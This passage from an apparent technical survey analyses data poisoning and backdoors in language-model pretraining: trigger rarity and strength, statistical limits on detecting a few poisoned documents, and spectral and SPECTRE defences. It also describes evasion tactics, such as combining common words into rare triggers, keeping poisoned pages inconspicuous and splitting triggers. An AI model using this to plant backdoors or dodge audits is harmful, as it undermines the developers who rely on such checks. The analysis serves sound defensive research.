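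A backdoor that meets the attacker's goals exists exactly when the capacity is at least one for groups that the attacker's triggers can reach. If the capacity is at least j, the attacker can plant j backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

Linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, give examples of both cases. Suppose inputs have d coordinates but clean data vary in only s of them. The classifier's weights on the other d − s coordinates don't affect how it labels clean data, so an attacker can use them freely, and the capacity is at least d − s. If clean data instead fill a convex region around the boundary, such as a ball, any tilt of the boundary changes the label of some clean inputs, so the capacity is zero and a backdoor is impossible.

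Web text seems much closer to the case with unused coordinates. Even a corpus of 260 million documents contains only a tiny fraction of the strings someone could type, and a network with billions of parameters has ample capacity to respond differently to a string missing from the corpus. Clean tests don't expose the backdoor for the same reason. In Manoj and Blum's definition, the backdoored classifier agrees with the correct one on clean data, so the two have the same average accuracy on that data.

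### Triggers that clean text also contains

If poisoning depends on local contamination, a constant number of poisoned documents should fail when the trigger is common in clean text. This is an inference from the argument above. Souly and colleagues used made-up triggers, so they did not test it. If a share q of clean documents contains the trigger, m is about qn and grows with the corpus. The table gives the local contamination from 250 poisoned documents in three cases.

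| Documents in the corpus | Trigger absent from clean text | Trigger in 1 clean document in 10 million | Trigger in 1 clean document in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 100% | 99% | 8.8% |
| 260 million | 100% | 91% | 0.95% |
| 2.6 billion | 100% | 49% | 0.10% |

For the most common of these triggers, an attacker needs 26,000 documents in the middle row and 260,000 in the bottom row to reach a local contamination of one half. The required number is again a fixed share of the corpus. In the intermediate case, the required number looks constant across the smaller corpora, and dilution appears only in the larger ones.

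The attacks on brand preferences by Graf and colleagues fit this prediction. It is less clear whether the result of Hu and colleagues does, since their backdoor worked far better with a file path than with a rare string. Their roughly 500,000 poisoned documents may have outnumbered any clean ones with similar paths. A model may also learn more easily from a trigger made of familiar pieces, so local contamination is probably not the only thing that determines how well a trigger works.

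The prediction offers limited reassurance anyway, because what matters is how many clean documents contain the whole trigger, and an attacker can reduce that number by combining conditions. If two words each appear on one page in 10,000 and occur independently, both appear on about one page in 100 million, or two or three pages in the running example. Real words cluster by topic, so the true number would often be higher, but requiring a third word would reduce it again.

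### How strong the trigger must be

Local contamination treats a trigger as either present or absent. But a network responds to degrees of similarity, so clean documents that only resemble the poisoned ones can also weaken a backdoor. Several theories account for this by treating each input as a point in space and the trigger as a shift in a certain direction. The length of the shift is the trigger's strength. In an image, strength might be the brightness of a patch. Text has no exact counterpart, but the closest is probably how distinctive the trigger string is in the model's internal representation.

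Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study how far this shift must move poisoned examples from clean ones. They call an attack successful if the model's error on both clean and triggered inputs is of the same order as the error of a model trained on clean data. For Gaussian clean data and a fixed poisoned share, the trigger's length must grow as √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Adding clean data makes the model trained on it more accurate, so the overlap between clean and poisoned inputs must shrink too. Because a Gaussian's tails thin out quickly, going from 1 million to 260 million documents requires a trigger only about 18% longer. If clean data don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds.

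These results hold the poisoned share fixed, and they don't carry over to sparse poisoning. The upper bound on the error for triggered inputs has the form

r/ρ + C(h/ρ)^b.

Here ρ is the poisoned share, r is the model's ordinary prediction error on the poisoned distribution, and h measures how far clean data extend in the trigger's direction. C and b are constants that depend on the loss function. If a fixed number k of the n documents are poisoned, then ρ = k/n and the first term becomes rn/k. Prediction error usually falls more slowly than 1/n, so this term grows with the corpus until the bound no longer guarantees anything.

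Wang and colleagues do not settle what happens when the poisoned share of the data shrinks toward zero. They conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm, and mention nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the training examples closest to an input. Suppose such a method takes the majority label among the 99 nearest documents. If the 250 poisoned documents are the closest ones to a triggered prompt, they determine the prediction however large the corpus is. If the developer raises the number of documents counted to 1,000 as the corpus grows, clean documents form the majority and determine the prediction instead.

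### Feature learning and the poisoned share

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* calculates how the strength needed depends on the poisoned share, which it calls π. It models a network by a single unit with the output

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The weights w respond to the input directly, while the squared term detects large movements forward or backward along the direction u. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts these examples by a trigger of strength α and gives them the other label. The paper compares a model without the squared term, which cannot learn new features, with one whose direction u has adapted to the trigger.

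Without feature learning, the poison tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input lies a distance α further along that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². With feature learning, the poison gives the squared term a weight proportional to πα², and a triggered input activates that term in proportion to α². The effect on the score is then proportional to πα⁴. To keep the attack equally successful as π shrinks, the attacker must increase the strength as follows:

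- without feature learning, α ∝ π^(−1/2);
- with feature learning, α ∝ π^(−1/4).

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the first model requires a trigger 100 times stronger and the second only 10 times stronger. Feature learning lets an attacker reach the highest possible success rate with a much weaker trigger, but it doesn't raise that rate, which is the same for both models as π goes to zero.

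Under the same scaling laws, the poison shifts the mean of the training inputs by an amount proportional to πα. Because α grows as π falls, a successful attack shifts the mean in proportion to π^(1/2) without feature learning and π^(3/4) with it. Making the poisoned share 10,000 times smaller therefore makes the shift 100 times smaller without feature learning and 1,000 times smaller with it. Accuracy on clean inputs changes even less, by an amount of order π². In this model, feature learning makes the backdoor both easier to plant and harder to detect in an average.

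The paper overstates its result by presenting it as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count, because feature learning only weakens the dependence on n. With k fixed, the poisoned share π = k/n falls as the dataset grows, so twenty times as much data still requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, compared with 4.5 times without feature learning. If the attacker keeps the same trigger, as Souly and colleagues did, the formula requires a constant share of poison, so k must grow in proportion to n.

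The calculation assumes unlimited data and contains only the share π, so it gives the same result for a hundred times more clean data as for a hundred times less poison. In the fine-tuning experiments, a hundredfold increase in clean examples barely mattered, while a hundredfold cut in the poisoned ones would have left less than one. Larger models might represent a trigger more distinctly, which could account for some of the extra strength in pretraining, but not for the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same. The paper's own experiments also used poisoned shares between 1% and 36%, at least 10,000 times the share in the running example.

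*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, May 2026) finds in theory that a stronger trigger can even harm the attack. The paper analyses linear models in which the number of features grows with the number of examples. The attacker chooses the trigger's strength in training, but its strength in use is fixed, as when an attacker can put only a small sticker on a road sign. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then falls, because the model classifies examples with a very strong trigger so easily that they hardly influence it. The researchers saw the same peak in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the data poisoned.

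The conflict with the previous theory is smaller than it seems, because that theory assumes the trigger is equally strong in training and in use. The exponents also agree where the two theories overlap. For the squared loss, the best training strength in Flynn and colleagues' analysis scales roughly as the poisoned share to the power −1/2, as it does in the model without feature learning. Their formula also implies that the model's response to the trigger at this strength shrinks in proportion to the square root of the share. If the formula still holds at very small shares, adding clean data would steadily weaken an attack with a fixed number of poisoned documents and a fixed trigger in use. This is another mismatch with the experiments on language models, and it suggests that linear theories leave out something important about how those models learn rare strings.

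The theories agree better on the trigger's direction. Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues both find that a trigger of a given length works best where clean data vary least. The formulas of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* imply this too, although its commentary states the opposite. An invented string such as plum-kettle-88 is an extreme case. A feature that counts its occurrences is zero in every clean document, so clean data don't vary in that direction at all. The attacker doesn't need to study the corpus to find such a direction. Manoj and Blum prove that for linear classifiers with a clear gap between the classes, a randomly chosen direction usually works if the inputs have many more dimensions than the clean data use.

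## When is a thin contamination statistically invisible?

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, states them in almost the same notation as Huber's model:

- clean: every document comes from P;
- poisoned: every document comes from (1 − ε)P + εQ.

A test is any rule that takes the documents and decides whether the corpus is clean or poisoned. It can raise a false alarm on a clean corpus or miss a poisoned one. An auditor who ignores the documents and raises the alarm at random 5% of the time has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 95%. The two rates add up to 1 for every rule that ignores the documents, so a test is informative only if its rates add up to less than 1.

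Suppose for now that the auditor knows P exactly and that the documents are independent of one another. Both assumptions favour the auditor.

### What an average can detect

Give each document a score, such as its perplexity, and rescale it so that clean documents have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose poisoned documents score δ higher on average. Then k of them raise the mean of the corpus by kδ/n, while chance alone moves it by about 1/√n. The ratio of the two is the z-score:

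z = kδ/√n.

A common standard for a convincing result is z = 3. In the running example, √n is about 16,100, so each poisoned document would have to score about 190 standard deviations above the clean mean to reach that standard. If clean scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 260 million would be only about six standard deviations above the mean. An auditor who sorted the documents by score would therefore find the poisoned ones at the top of the list.

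If 0.1% of the corpus were poisoned, k would be 260,000 and a much smaller shift, 0.19 standard deviations, would be enough. Adding data at the same share would reduce the necessary shift further, whereas with k fixed, every hundredfold increase in n multiplies it by ten.

Averaging higher powers of the score, rather than the score itself, considerably reduces the shift needed for detection because higher powers give more weight to extreme documents. For z = 3, the required shift is about 16.5 standard deviations for squared scores and about 6.4 for fourth powers. Covariance tests average squares and products of features, so they fall between averages of raw scores and averages of fourth powers.

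### A limit on every test

Whether a thin contamination is statistically invisible depends on how much the poison distribution Q differs from the clean distribution P. Let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more likely document x is under Q than under P. The chi-squared divergence χ²(Q‖P) is the average of (r − 1)² over clean documents. It is zero if Q and P are the same, and large if the kinds of documents common in poison are very rare in clean text.

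*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a limit for a related problem, in which an auditor tests whether a model saw some of a benchmark's questions during training. The proof for a fixed number of contaminated questions applies equally to poisoned documents.

If the auditor knew which k documents to suspect, they could measure the evidence against them by multiplying their r values. Without that knowledge, the best they can do is average this product over every possible set of k documents. If this average stays close to 1 on clean data, the two hypotheses are nearly impossible to tell apart.

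Its mean square measures how far it strays. Squaring it produces a term for each pair of possible sets. In each term, a document in only one of the two sets contributes a factor of 1, because r averages 1 on clean data, and a document in both contributes 1 + χ². The mean square is therefore the average of (1 + χ²)^J, where J is the number of documents that two randomly chosen sets share.

In a large corpus, J is nearly always zero. Two random choices of 250 documents from 260 million share k²/n documents on average, or one in every 4,160 pairs of choices. Shihab and colleagues show that the mean square is at most exp(k²χ²/n). The chi-squared divergence of the whole sample is then at most exp(k²χ²/n) − 1, and every test satisfies

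false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − ½√(exp(k²χ²/n) − 1),

where the miss rate is an average over all the possible sets of poisoned documents.

If χ² = 1 in the running example, the right-hand side is 0.992, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the poison at most 5.8% of the time. More generally, if χ² stays bounded and k is far below √n, no test can reliably detect the poison, even one that uses the full text of every document. The example's 250 poisoned documents would equal √n in a corpus of 62,500 documents and fall below it in any larger corpus.

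Shihab and colleagues also show that any score's poisoned and clean means differ by at most √χ² clean standard deviations. An average of that score therefore has an expected z of at most k√χ²/√n. The score r − 1 attains this maximum, and when χ² is fixed and r is not too variable, no other test does better near the limit. Average perplexity therefore performs poorly more because it uses perplexity than because it averages. However, an auditor can rarely calculate r, because that requires knowing what the attacker wrote.

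*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any poisoning which works is detectable, but only in the sense that a test can do better than guessing. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but a test that detects 5.8% of poisoned corpora with a 5% false alarm rate also does better than guessing, and nobody could use it. The paper also assumes that the data source was clean at some earlier point, which gives the auditor something to compare with.

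### How a rare string escapes the limit

The bound gives no guarantee when χ² is large enough, and χ² can be very large for a rare string. Suppose every poisoned document contains a feature that appears in a fraction q of clean documents. Then χ² is at least 1/q − 1. If m = qn is the number of clean documents with the feature, then for small q the term k²χ²/n in the bound is at least about k²/m, which depends on the corpus size only through m.

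The matching test is to count the documents with the feature and compare the count with m. Chance moves the count by about √m, so the poison gives

z = k/√m.

Detection depends on the number of poisoned pages, k, and the number of clean pages containing the trigger, m. These also set the local contamination, k/(k + m), which determines whether a lookup table would learn the backdoor. Suppose there are 250 poisoned pages. If 26,000 clean pages contain the trigger, z is only 1.6, but local contamination is below 1% and the backdoor should fail. If 250 clean pages contain it, local contamination is one half and z is about 16. An attacker needs about m poisoned pages to control the prediction, but a few times √m are enough to be detected. In this simple model, any trigger common enough among the poisoned pages to work is also common enough to be detected by counting the right feature.

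When no clean page can contain the feature, χ² is infinite. Cai and Wu (2014) point out in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that the best test then simply declares the data contaminated if any observation falls where P never puts one. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) gives the smallest detectable share as generally of order 1/√n, but says it can fall to order 1/n if the contamination lands in regions that are rare under P. The number of contaminated documents needed for detection then falls from about √n to a handful.

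The auditor still has to look at the right feature. If each document is reduced to a score, the limit applies to the distributions of that score instead of to P and Q. Suppose the pages with plum-kettle-88 have the same distribution of lengths as ordinary pages. Then χ² for length is zero, and no test on lengths can detect them, although χ² for the full text is infinite. Kotekal raises this as a general worry about reducing rich data to a single number, since it is often unclear whether the number keeps the relevant information.

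### The detection boundary

Many scores fall between these extremes: poison raises them, but not to values that clean documents never reach. Statisticians know exactly how large the rise must be if both kinds of score follow a bell curve with the same spread. They write rarity and strength as powers and logarithms of n:

ε = n^(−β) and δ = √(2r ln n),

where r is now a number that measures strength. The Ingster–Donoho–Jin detection boundary, named after the statisticians who derived it, is

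- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

As n grows, the sum of the best test's false-positive and false-negative rates approaches 0 if r is above the boundary and 1 if r is below it.

When β is less than 1/2, there are more than √n poisoned documents, and a test on the mean or the variance can succeed. Cai and Wu remark that most tests based on empirical moments have no power when β is above 1/2. Moments are averages of powers of the scores, and the contamination is too thin to affect them. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's classical method, which combines many p-values by adding their logarithms, also has no power in this range.

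In the running example, β is about 0.715 and the boundary is at r = 0.215, or δ = 2.9 standard deviations. On the upper line of the formula, the boundary simplifies to

δ = √ln(n/k²).

The chi-squared bound gives almost the same number. For a bell curve shifted by δ, χ² = exp(δ²) − 1, so k²χ²/n reaches 1 at a shift of 2.9. At a shift of 2, χ² is about 54, and any test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the poison at most 11% of the time.

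The best test can therefore detect a shift of about 3 standard deviations, while the average requires a shift of 190. Almost all of the range that the average misses could be covered by choosing a better summary of the same score. Below about 3, it is mathematically impossible for any test based on this score to detect the shift reliably.

Some poisoned documents may be odder than others. Cai and Wu show that when shifts of this order vary from one observation to another, the largest possible shift sets the detection boundary. An attacker would therefore have to keep every page inconspicuous, since a few conspicuous ones could reveal the contamination. Poison can also be detectable without a higher average score. In the running example, under the version of the boundary for unequal spreads, it is detectable if its scores spread about 1.9 times as widely as clean ones.

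### Higher criticism, step by step

Higher criticism reaches the boundary without needing ε or δ in advance. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested a second test, on the number of significant results. In the story, that test's statistic is −0.43, and a value of 2 or more would suggest a real effect.

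Tukey's version uses a single significance level. Donoho and Jin try every level and keep the most striking result. Applied to a corpus, the method works like this:

1. Convert each document's score to a p-value, the chance that a clean document would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values, with the smallest first. In a clean corpus, the i-th smallest should be close to i/n.
3. For each i, calculate how far the i-th p-value, p₍ᵢ₎, falls below that, in standard deviations: √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
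4. Take the largest of these values over the smaller half of the p-values, leaving out any p-value below 1/n.
5. Raise the alarm if the result exceeds a critical value, which the auditor finds by simulating clean data.

Step 4 leaves out the smallest p-values because even one can produce a huge result in clean data. In simulations with 125,000 p-values, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* finds that including them raises the critical value for a false alarm rate of one in a thousand from about 5 to more than 31. At a 5% false alarm rate, the critical value without them is 3.3. This value rises very slowly with n. The review's approximation gives about 3.4 for the running example.

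The table shows that if the 250 poisoned documents score 4 standard deviations above the clean mean, the z for the average score would be 0.06.

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Clean documents expected above it | Typical chance variation | Poisoned documents above it | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 million | 2,400 | 244 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 351,000 | 592 | 210 | 0.4 |
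| 4 | 8,200 | 91 | 125 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 75 | 8.6 | 40 | 4.6 |
| 5.5 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 17 | 7.5 |

Raising the threshold removes most of the poisoned documents, but it removes clean documents far faster. Donoho and Jin find that, for weak signals, the most informative threshold is twice the shift, where few poisoned documents remain. An auditor who looked near 4, the typical poisoned score, would find no convincing evidence of poisoning.

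Moderate thresholds fail because they let through many clean documents, which makes m large and z = k/√m small. If one clean document in 4,160 passes, then m is 62,500 and z is at most about 1, even if all 250 poisoned documents pass with extreme scores. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) also finds that, when the test is limited to a range of significance levels, dropping the moderate p-values reduces power only slightly, while dropping too much of the extreme tail makes very sparse signals undetectable at any strength on the boundary.

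Higher criticism needs only the distribution of the scores. Nearly everything the test uses would fit in a small dataset summary that counts the scores above each of a few dozen thresholds, most of them far out in the tail. A published mean and standard deviation, or a histogram whose last bar covers everything above 3, would omit the detail in the tail that the test needs.

### Looking only at the largest score

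A simpler tail statistic is the highest score in the corpus. With 260 million clean documents, a test with a 5% false alarm rate needs a threshold of about 6.3 standard deviations above the clean mean. A typical poisoned document can score well below this threshold, because only one of them has to exceed it, and the highest of 250 often scores at least 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. The test therefore has an 80% chance of detecting the poison if the poisoned documents' mean score is about 3.8 standard deviations above the clean mean.

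The asymptotic boundary for this test is (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β between 1/2 and 1, which can also be written as

δ = √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln k).

For the running example this gives 2.90, compared with 2.89 for the best possible test. With so few poisoned documents and bell-shaped scores, higher criticism has almost no advantage over checking the top-ranked documents.

Higher criticism has a clearer advantage when the poison is more plentiful and weaker. Its inventors simulated a million scores, with 1,000 of them raised by 2 standard deviations. Across 100 repetitions, higher criticism separated these data well from clean data. By comparison, the average score would have an expected z of 2, and a test based on the largest score, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect the raised scores about 40% of the time.

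Heavy tails also favour higher criticism. Suppose scores follow a double exponential distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. By Donoho and Jin's boundaries for this case, higher criticism needs a shift of about 5.9 standard deviations in the running example, and the largest-value test needs about 9.8. The scores of web documents probably have tails at least this heavy, given how much garbled text the web contains. If so, the figure of 2.9 is too optimistic for most real scores.

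### A growing corpus with the same 250 documents

The next table gives the shift, in standard deviations, that each method needs if the scores are bell-shaped. The number of clean documents increases while k stays at 250.

| Documents in the corpus | Average score, z = 3 | Detection boundary | Largest score, 5% false alarms and 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 61 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 260 million | 190 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
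| 2.6 billion | 610 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 26 billion | 1,900 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Making the corpus a thousand times larger makes the average about 32 times less sensitive, but it raises the score that poisoned documents need for detection by the tail statistics by only about one standard deviation. This boundary keeps rising with n, roughly in step with the highest clean score, so moderately odd poison eventually becomes undetectable among odd clean documents. Once the corpus exceeds k⁴ documents, about 3.9 billion, the largest score has the same detection boundary as the best test.

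An attacker gains little by waiting for corpora to grow. Rewriting the poisoned pages to score 2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4 would hide them far better, provided the attacker can guess which score the auditor uses.

### Which assumptions fail for web text

The boundary describes what happens as n goes to infinity. Donoho and Jin warn that reliable detection close to it can require an enormous sample. The gap between 2.9 and 3.8 for the largest score shows that the problem is substantial even at 260 million documents.

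Approximations can also fail badly in small audits. Shihab and colleagues used a bell-curve formula to calculate how many benchmark questions an audit needed for an 80% chance of detection. In all nine set-ups that passed their checks on the clean and contaminated samples, the actual detection rate was lower, between 1% and 74%. When they simulated the actual test on calibration data, the plans achieved 79% to 92% in eight set-ups, and the planner produced no number for the ninth. An auditor of a corpus would be wise to simulate the test too.

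Web pages are not independent, because many are copies of one another or come from a shared template. Suppose that odd clean pages come in groups of ten near-identical copies. The expected number of clean documents above a threshold of 5 is still 75, but the standard deviation rises from 8.6 to about 27, so the 40 poisoned documents in the earlier table produce an excess of 1.5 standard deviations instead of 4.6. Shihab and colleagues handle this by counting each group of near-duplicates as one item. According to the review of higher criticism, strong correlations can spoil the basic method, but a modified version can exploit them if the auditor knows them or can estimate them accurately.

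The calculations also assume a score on which poison stands out. Perplexity would probably work against the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, but it is much less promising against a page of ordinary gardening advice that ends in a limerick. An auditor can try many scores, though at least one must respond to the poison. If the scores have bell-shaped tails, testing the largest value of 1,000 different scores at the same overall false alarm rate raises the necessary shift only from about 3.8 to 4.8 standard deviations.

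The assumption that the auditor knows P is probably the most damaging. It does hold for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a developer puts into a model's output to recognise it later. Because the developer designs the pattern, the p-values of unwatermarked text have a known distribution. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) proves that higher criticism then matches the power of the best test. Human edits dilute the watermark, much as clean documents dilute poison. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) shows that tests which add up evidence over all tokens generally do not reach the optimal boundary in this case, and proposes a goodness-of-fit test that adapts to the unknown share of watermarked text.

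The auditor has to estimate the distribution of web text, and tail statistics are very sensitive to errors in that estimate. If the true standard deviation of clean scores is 2% larger than the auditor believes, about 123 clean documents will exceed the threshold of 5, rather than the expected 75. Those 48 extra documents are more than the 250 poisoned documents add to the count.

Geneticists face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In the review's example of 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients, higher criticism gave a p-value of about 0.00005 when the analysts assumed the scores followed a bell curve. When they estimated the clean distribution by shuffling the data, the p-value was about 0.01, 200 times larger. Shuffling works there because it breaks the link between a patient's genes and the diagnosis. A web corpus has no such labels to shuffle, and shuffling would leave the poisoned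 pages in it.

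## What do spectral signatures need in order to work?

The tail tests need a score that separates poisoned documents from clean ones, and the auditor has to choose it in advance. A covariance matrix can sometimes supply this score. If poison causes much of the variation in the direction where documents differ most, each document's position along that direction is a good score. Tran, Li and Mądry found in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that image classifiers trained on poisoned data tend to create such a direction in their internal representations. They call this a spectral signature.

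Their method needs labelled data and a guess at the largest plausible number of poisoned examples:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the network's representation of each, a list of d numbers from one of its later layers.
3. Subtract the average of these lists from each one.
4. Find the top singular vector of the result. This is the direction in which the centred representations vary most, and it is also the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
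5. Score each example by the square of its position along this direction.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the guess.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

Steps 3 and 4 need only a mean and a covariance matrix, which are dataset summaries. Step 5 uses the individual examples, so the method can both detect poisoning and locate the poisoned examples.

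### Results on images

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel, to 250 or 500 images from one class and labelled them as another class. For example, they labelled marked images of planes as birds.

In the experiment with planes and birds, the poison changed the length of the average representation by only 0.1%, but it raised the top singular value by 35%, from 1,194 to 1,613. The top value went from 7% to 34% above the second-largest value, a gap that a defender can see without a clean copy of the data. When the poison consisted of cars labelled as cats, the top value rose by 85%.

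Removal usually eliminated nearly all the poisoned images. After retraining, the attack success rate was typically within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%. The worst case left 57 of 250 poisoned images, in an attack that had worked on only 74% of triggered images before removal. When a backdoor in the same type of network had worked on more than 97% of triggered images, removal never left more than four poisoned images. A network that has learned a backdoor thoroughly seems to separate poisoned examples from clean ones more cleanly.

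The same procedure found no usable signal in the raw pixels. Photographs of birds differ in so many ways that one changed pixel adds almost nothing to their variation. The pixel matters far more inside the trained network, because it alone determines the label, and training amplifies whatever helps predict labels. So the covariance matrix has to come from a model that has learned the backdoor. An ordinary embedding model that has never seen plum-kettle-88 would probably represent the limerick pages as pages about gardening and bus timetables, and their covariance matrix would show nothing odd.

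### How far apart the clean and poisoned examples must be

Let Δ be the difference between the average clean and average poisoned representation. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_P + εΣ_Q + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned examples. The last term is the signature. It adds variance of about ε|Δ|² along the line that joins the two averages and none at right angles to it.

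Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if this extra variance is large enough. Suppose neither kind of example has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The leading direction then points mostly along Δ. Some cut-off along it has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples on the far side and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones on the near side. The clean and poisoned averages must be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,500σ apart in the running example. With k fixed, this distance grows as √n.

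The lemma assumes unlimited data. Its finite-sample version also requires n to be at least of the order of d ln n/ε, so k must be at least of the order of d ln n. For representations of 1,000 numbers and 260 million documents, that is roughly 19,000 poisoned documents, ignoring an unknown constant. The guarantee probably doesn't cover 250 poisoned documents, however far their representations are from the clean ones.

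Failing to meet the condition does not prove that the method fails. The proof allows for clean data with very heavy tails, and better-behaved data need much less separation. Random-matrix theory gives the exact point at which a leading direction becomes visible in the simplest case, where clean representations are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction. Even then, some directions vary more than others in any finite sample, purely by chance. According to *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026), extra variance in one direction pushes an eigenvalue clear of this noise only if it exceeds σ²√(d/n). For poison, the condition is

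(k/n)|Δ|² > σ²√(d/n).

With d = 1,000, the running example needs a distance of about 45σ. The change at this threshold is abrupt. *Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components* (2019) describes the leading direction below the threshold as spread over all coordinates, so it doesn't show where the poison lies. Above the threshold, the leading direction is at a nearly fixed angle to the true direction. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents the threshold as a limit on principal component analysis, the general method of looking for structure in leading directions.

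A fixed set of 250 poisoned documents gets harder to detect as the corpus grows. If d stays fixed, the threshold shrinks as 1/√n, so any extra variance of a fixed size eventually becomes detectable. But the extra variance from 250 documents shrinks faster, as 1/n. A corpus a hundred times larger therefore requires a distance about 3.2 times greater.

At 45σ, an auditor could do better by measuring each document's distance from the centre than by using the leading direction. In this idealised setting, nearly all clean documents lie about 32σ from the centre, with very little spread, so a poisoned document only 18σ from the clean average would typically lie farther out than every clean one. The leading direction pools weak evidence from many poisoned documents, but here it would take a few thousand of them before pooling helped. Real representations are less tidy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments,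 the lengths of clean and poisoned representations overlapped substantially, and the leading direction separated the two much better.

### Natural structure in the clean data

Representations of clean text vary more in some directions than in others, probably most with language, topic and format. The poison's direction becomes the leading one only if it has more variance than any of these. If clean documents have just 1% more variance in some other direction than in the poison's, the necessary distance in the running example rises from 45σ to about 100σ. If they have twice as much, it rises to about 1,000σ.

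Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets". The method still worked, leaving at most six poisoned images in any run. But this is weak evidence that it would work on a corpus as varied as one that contains legal contracts, recipes and forum arguments in dozens of languages.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that even within a single image class, the direction separating poison from clean images often has low variance, so the direction of greatest variance doesn't reveal the poison. They whiten the data, rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Suppose clean documents have a standard deviation of 20 along a topic direction and 1 along the poison's direction, where the poisoned documents are 10 units from the clean mean. Before whitening, the topic direction has the most variance.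 Whitening reduces its clean standard deviation to 1 and leaves the poisoned documents 10 standard deviations from the clean mean.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean data, which the defender doesn't have. Using the covariance of the whole dataset wouldn't expose the poison, because every direction would then have the same variance, including the poisoned one. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator that limits the influence of outliers. Because robust estimation in thousands of dimensions needs too much data, SPECTRE first keeps only a few dozen leading directions. After whitening, it scores each example with a compromise between its total distance from the centre and its position along the new leading direction.

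The table shows the results when Hayase and colleagues added images of trucks with one marked pixel to the 5,000 images of deer. They let both methods remove 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones.

| Poisoned images | Attack success without a defence | Poisoned images removed by the original method | Poisoned images removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 249 |
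| 125 | 63% | 0 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 59 |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

With 125 poisoned images, the original method removed only clean images, and the attack success rate rose to 83% after retraining. SPECTRE failed only with 15 poisoned images, which were too few to plant the backdoor. Whitening with the ordinary covariance instead of the robust one caught 51 of the 125 poisoned images.

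An attacker can weaken the signature by dividing the poisoned images among several triggers, then using all the triggers at once on the trained model. With 250 poisoned images split among three pixel triggers, the original method removed none and SPECTRE removed 241. SPECTRE was less reliable when Hayase and colleagues changed the classes involved. In one case with 125 poisoned images and three pixel triggers, it removed only one, and the attack still worked 67% of the time after retraining. The researchers suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned images in a layer before the one they examined.

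### Why whitening does not rescue the running example

Whitening deals with natural structure, but it needs far more data as the share of poison falls. Hayase and colleagues cite a guarantee for the robust estimator that requires about d²/ε² examples. For d = 1,000 and one poisoned document in a million, that is about 10¹⁸ documents. The auditor could accept a coarser estimate, but a 1% error in the whitened variances would again raise the necessary distance to about 100σ.

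Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, prove a guarantee for the whole procedure when clean and poisoned representations are both Gaussian. Apart from a term for the poison's own spread, the required separation after whitening grows only as √ln(1/ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Reducing that share from 5% to one in a million roughly doubles the required separation, whereas under the condition of Tran and colleagues it rises more than two hundredfold.

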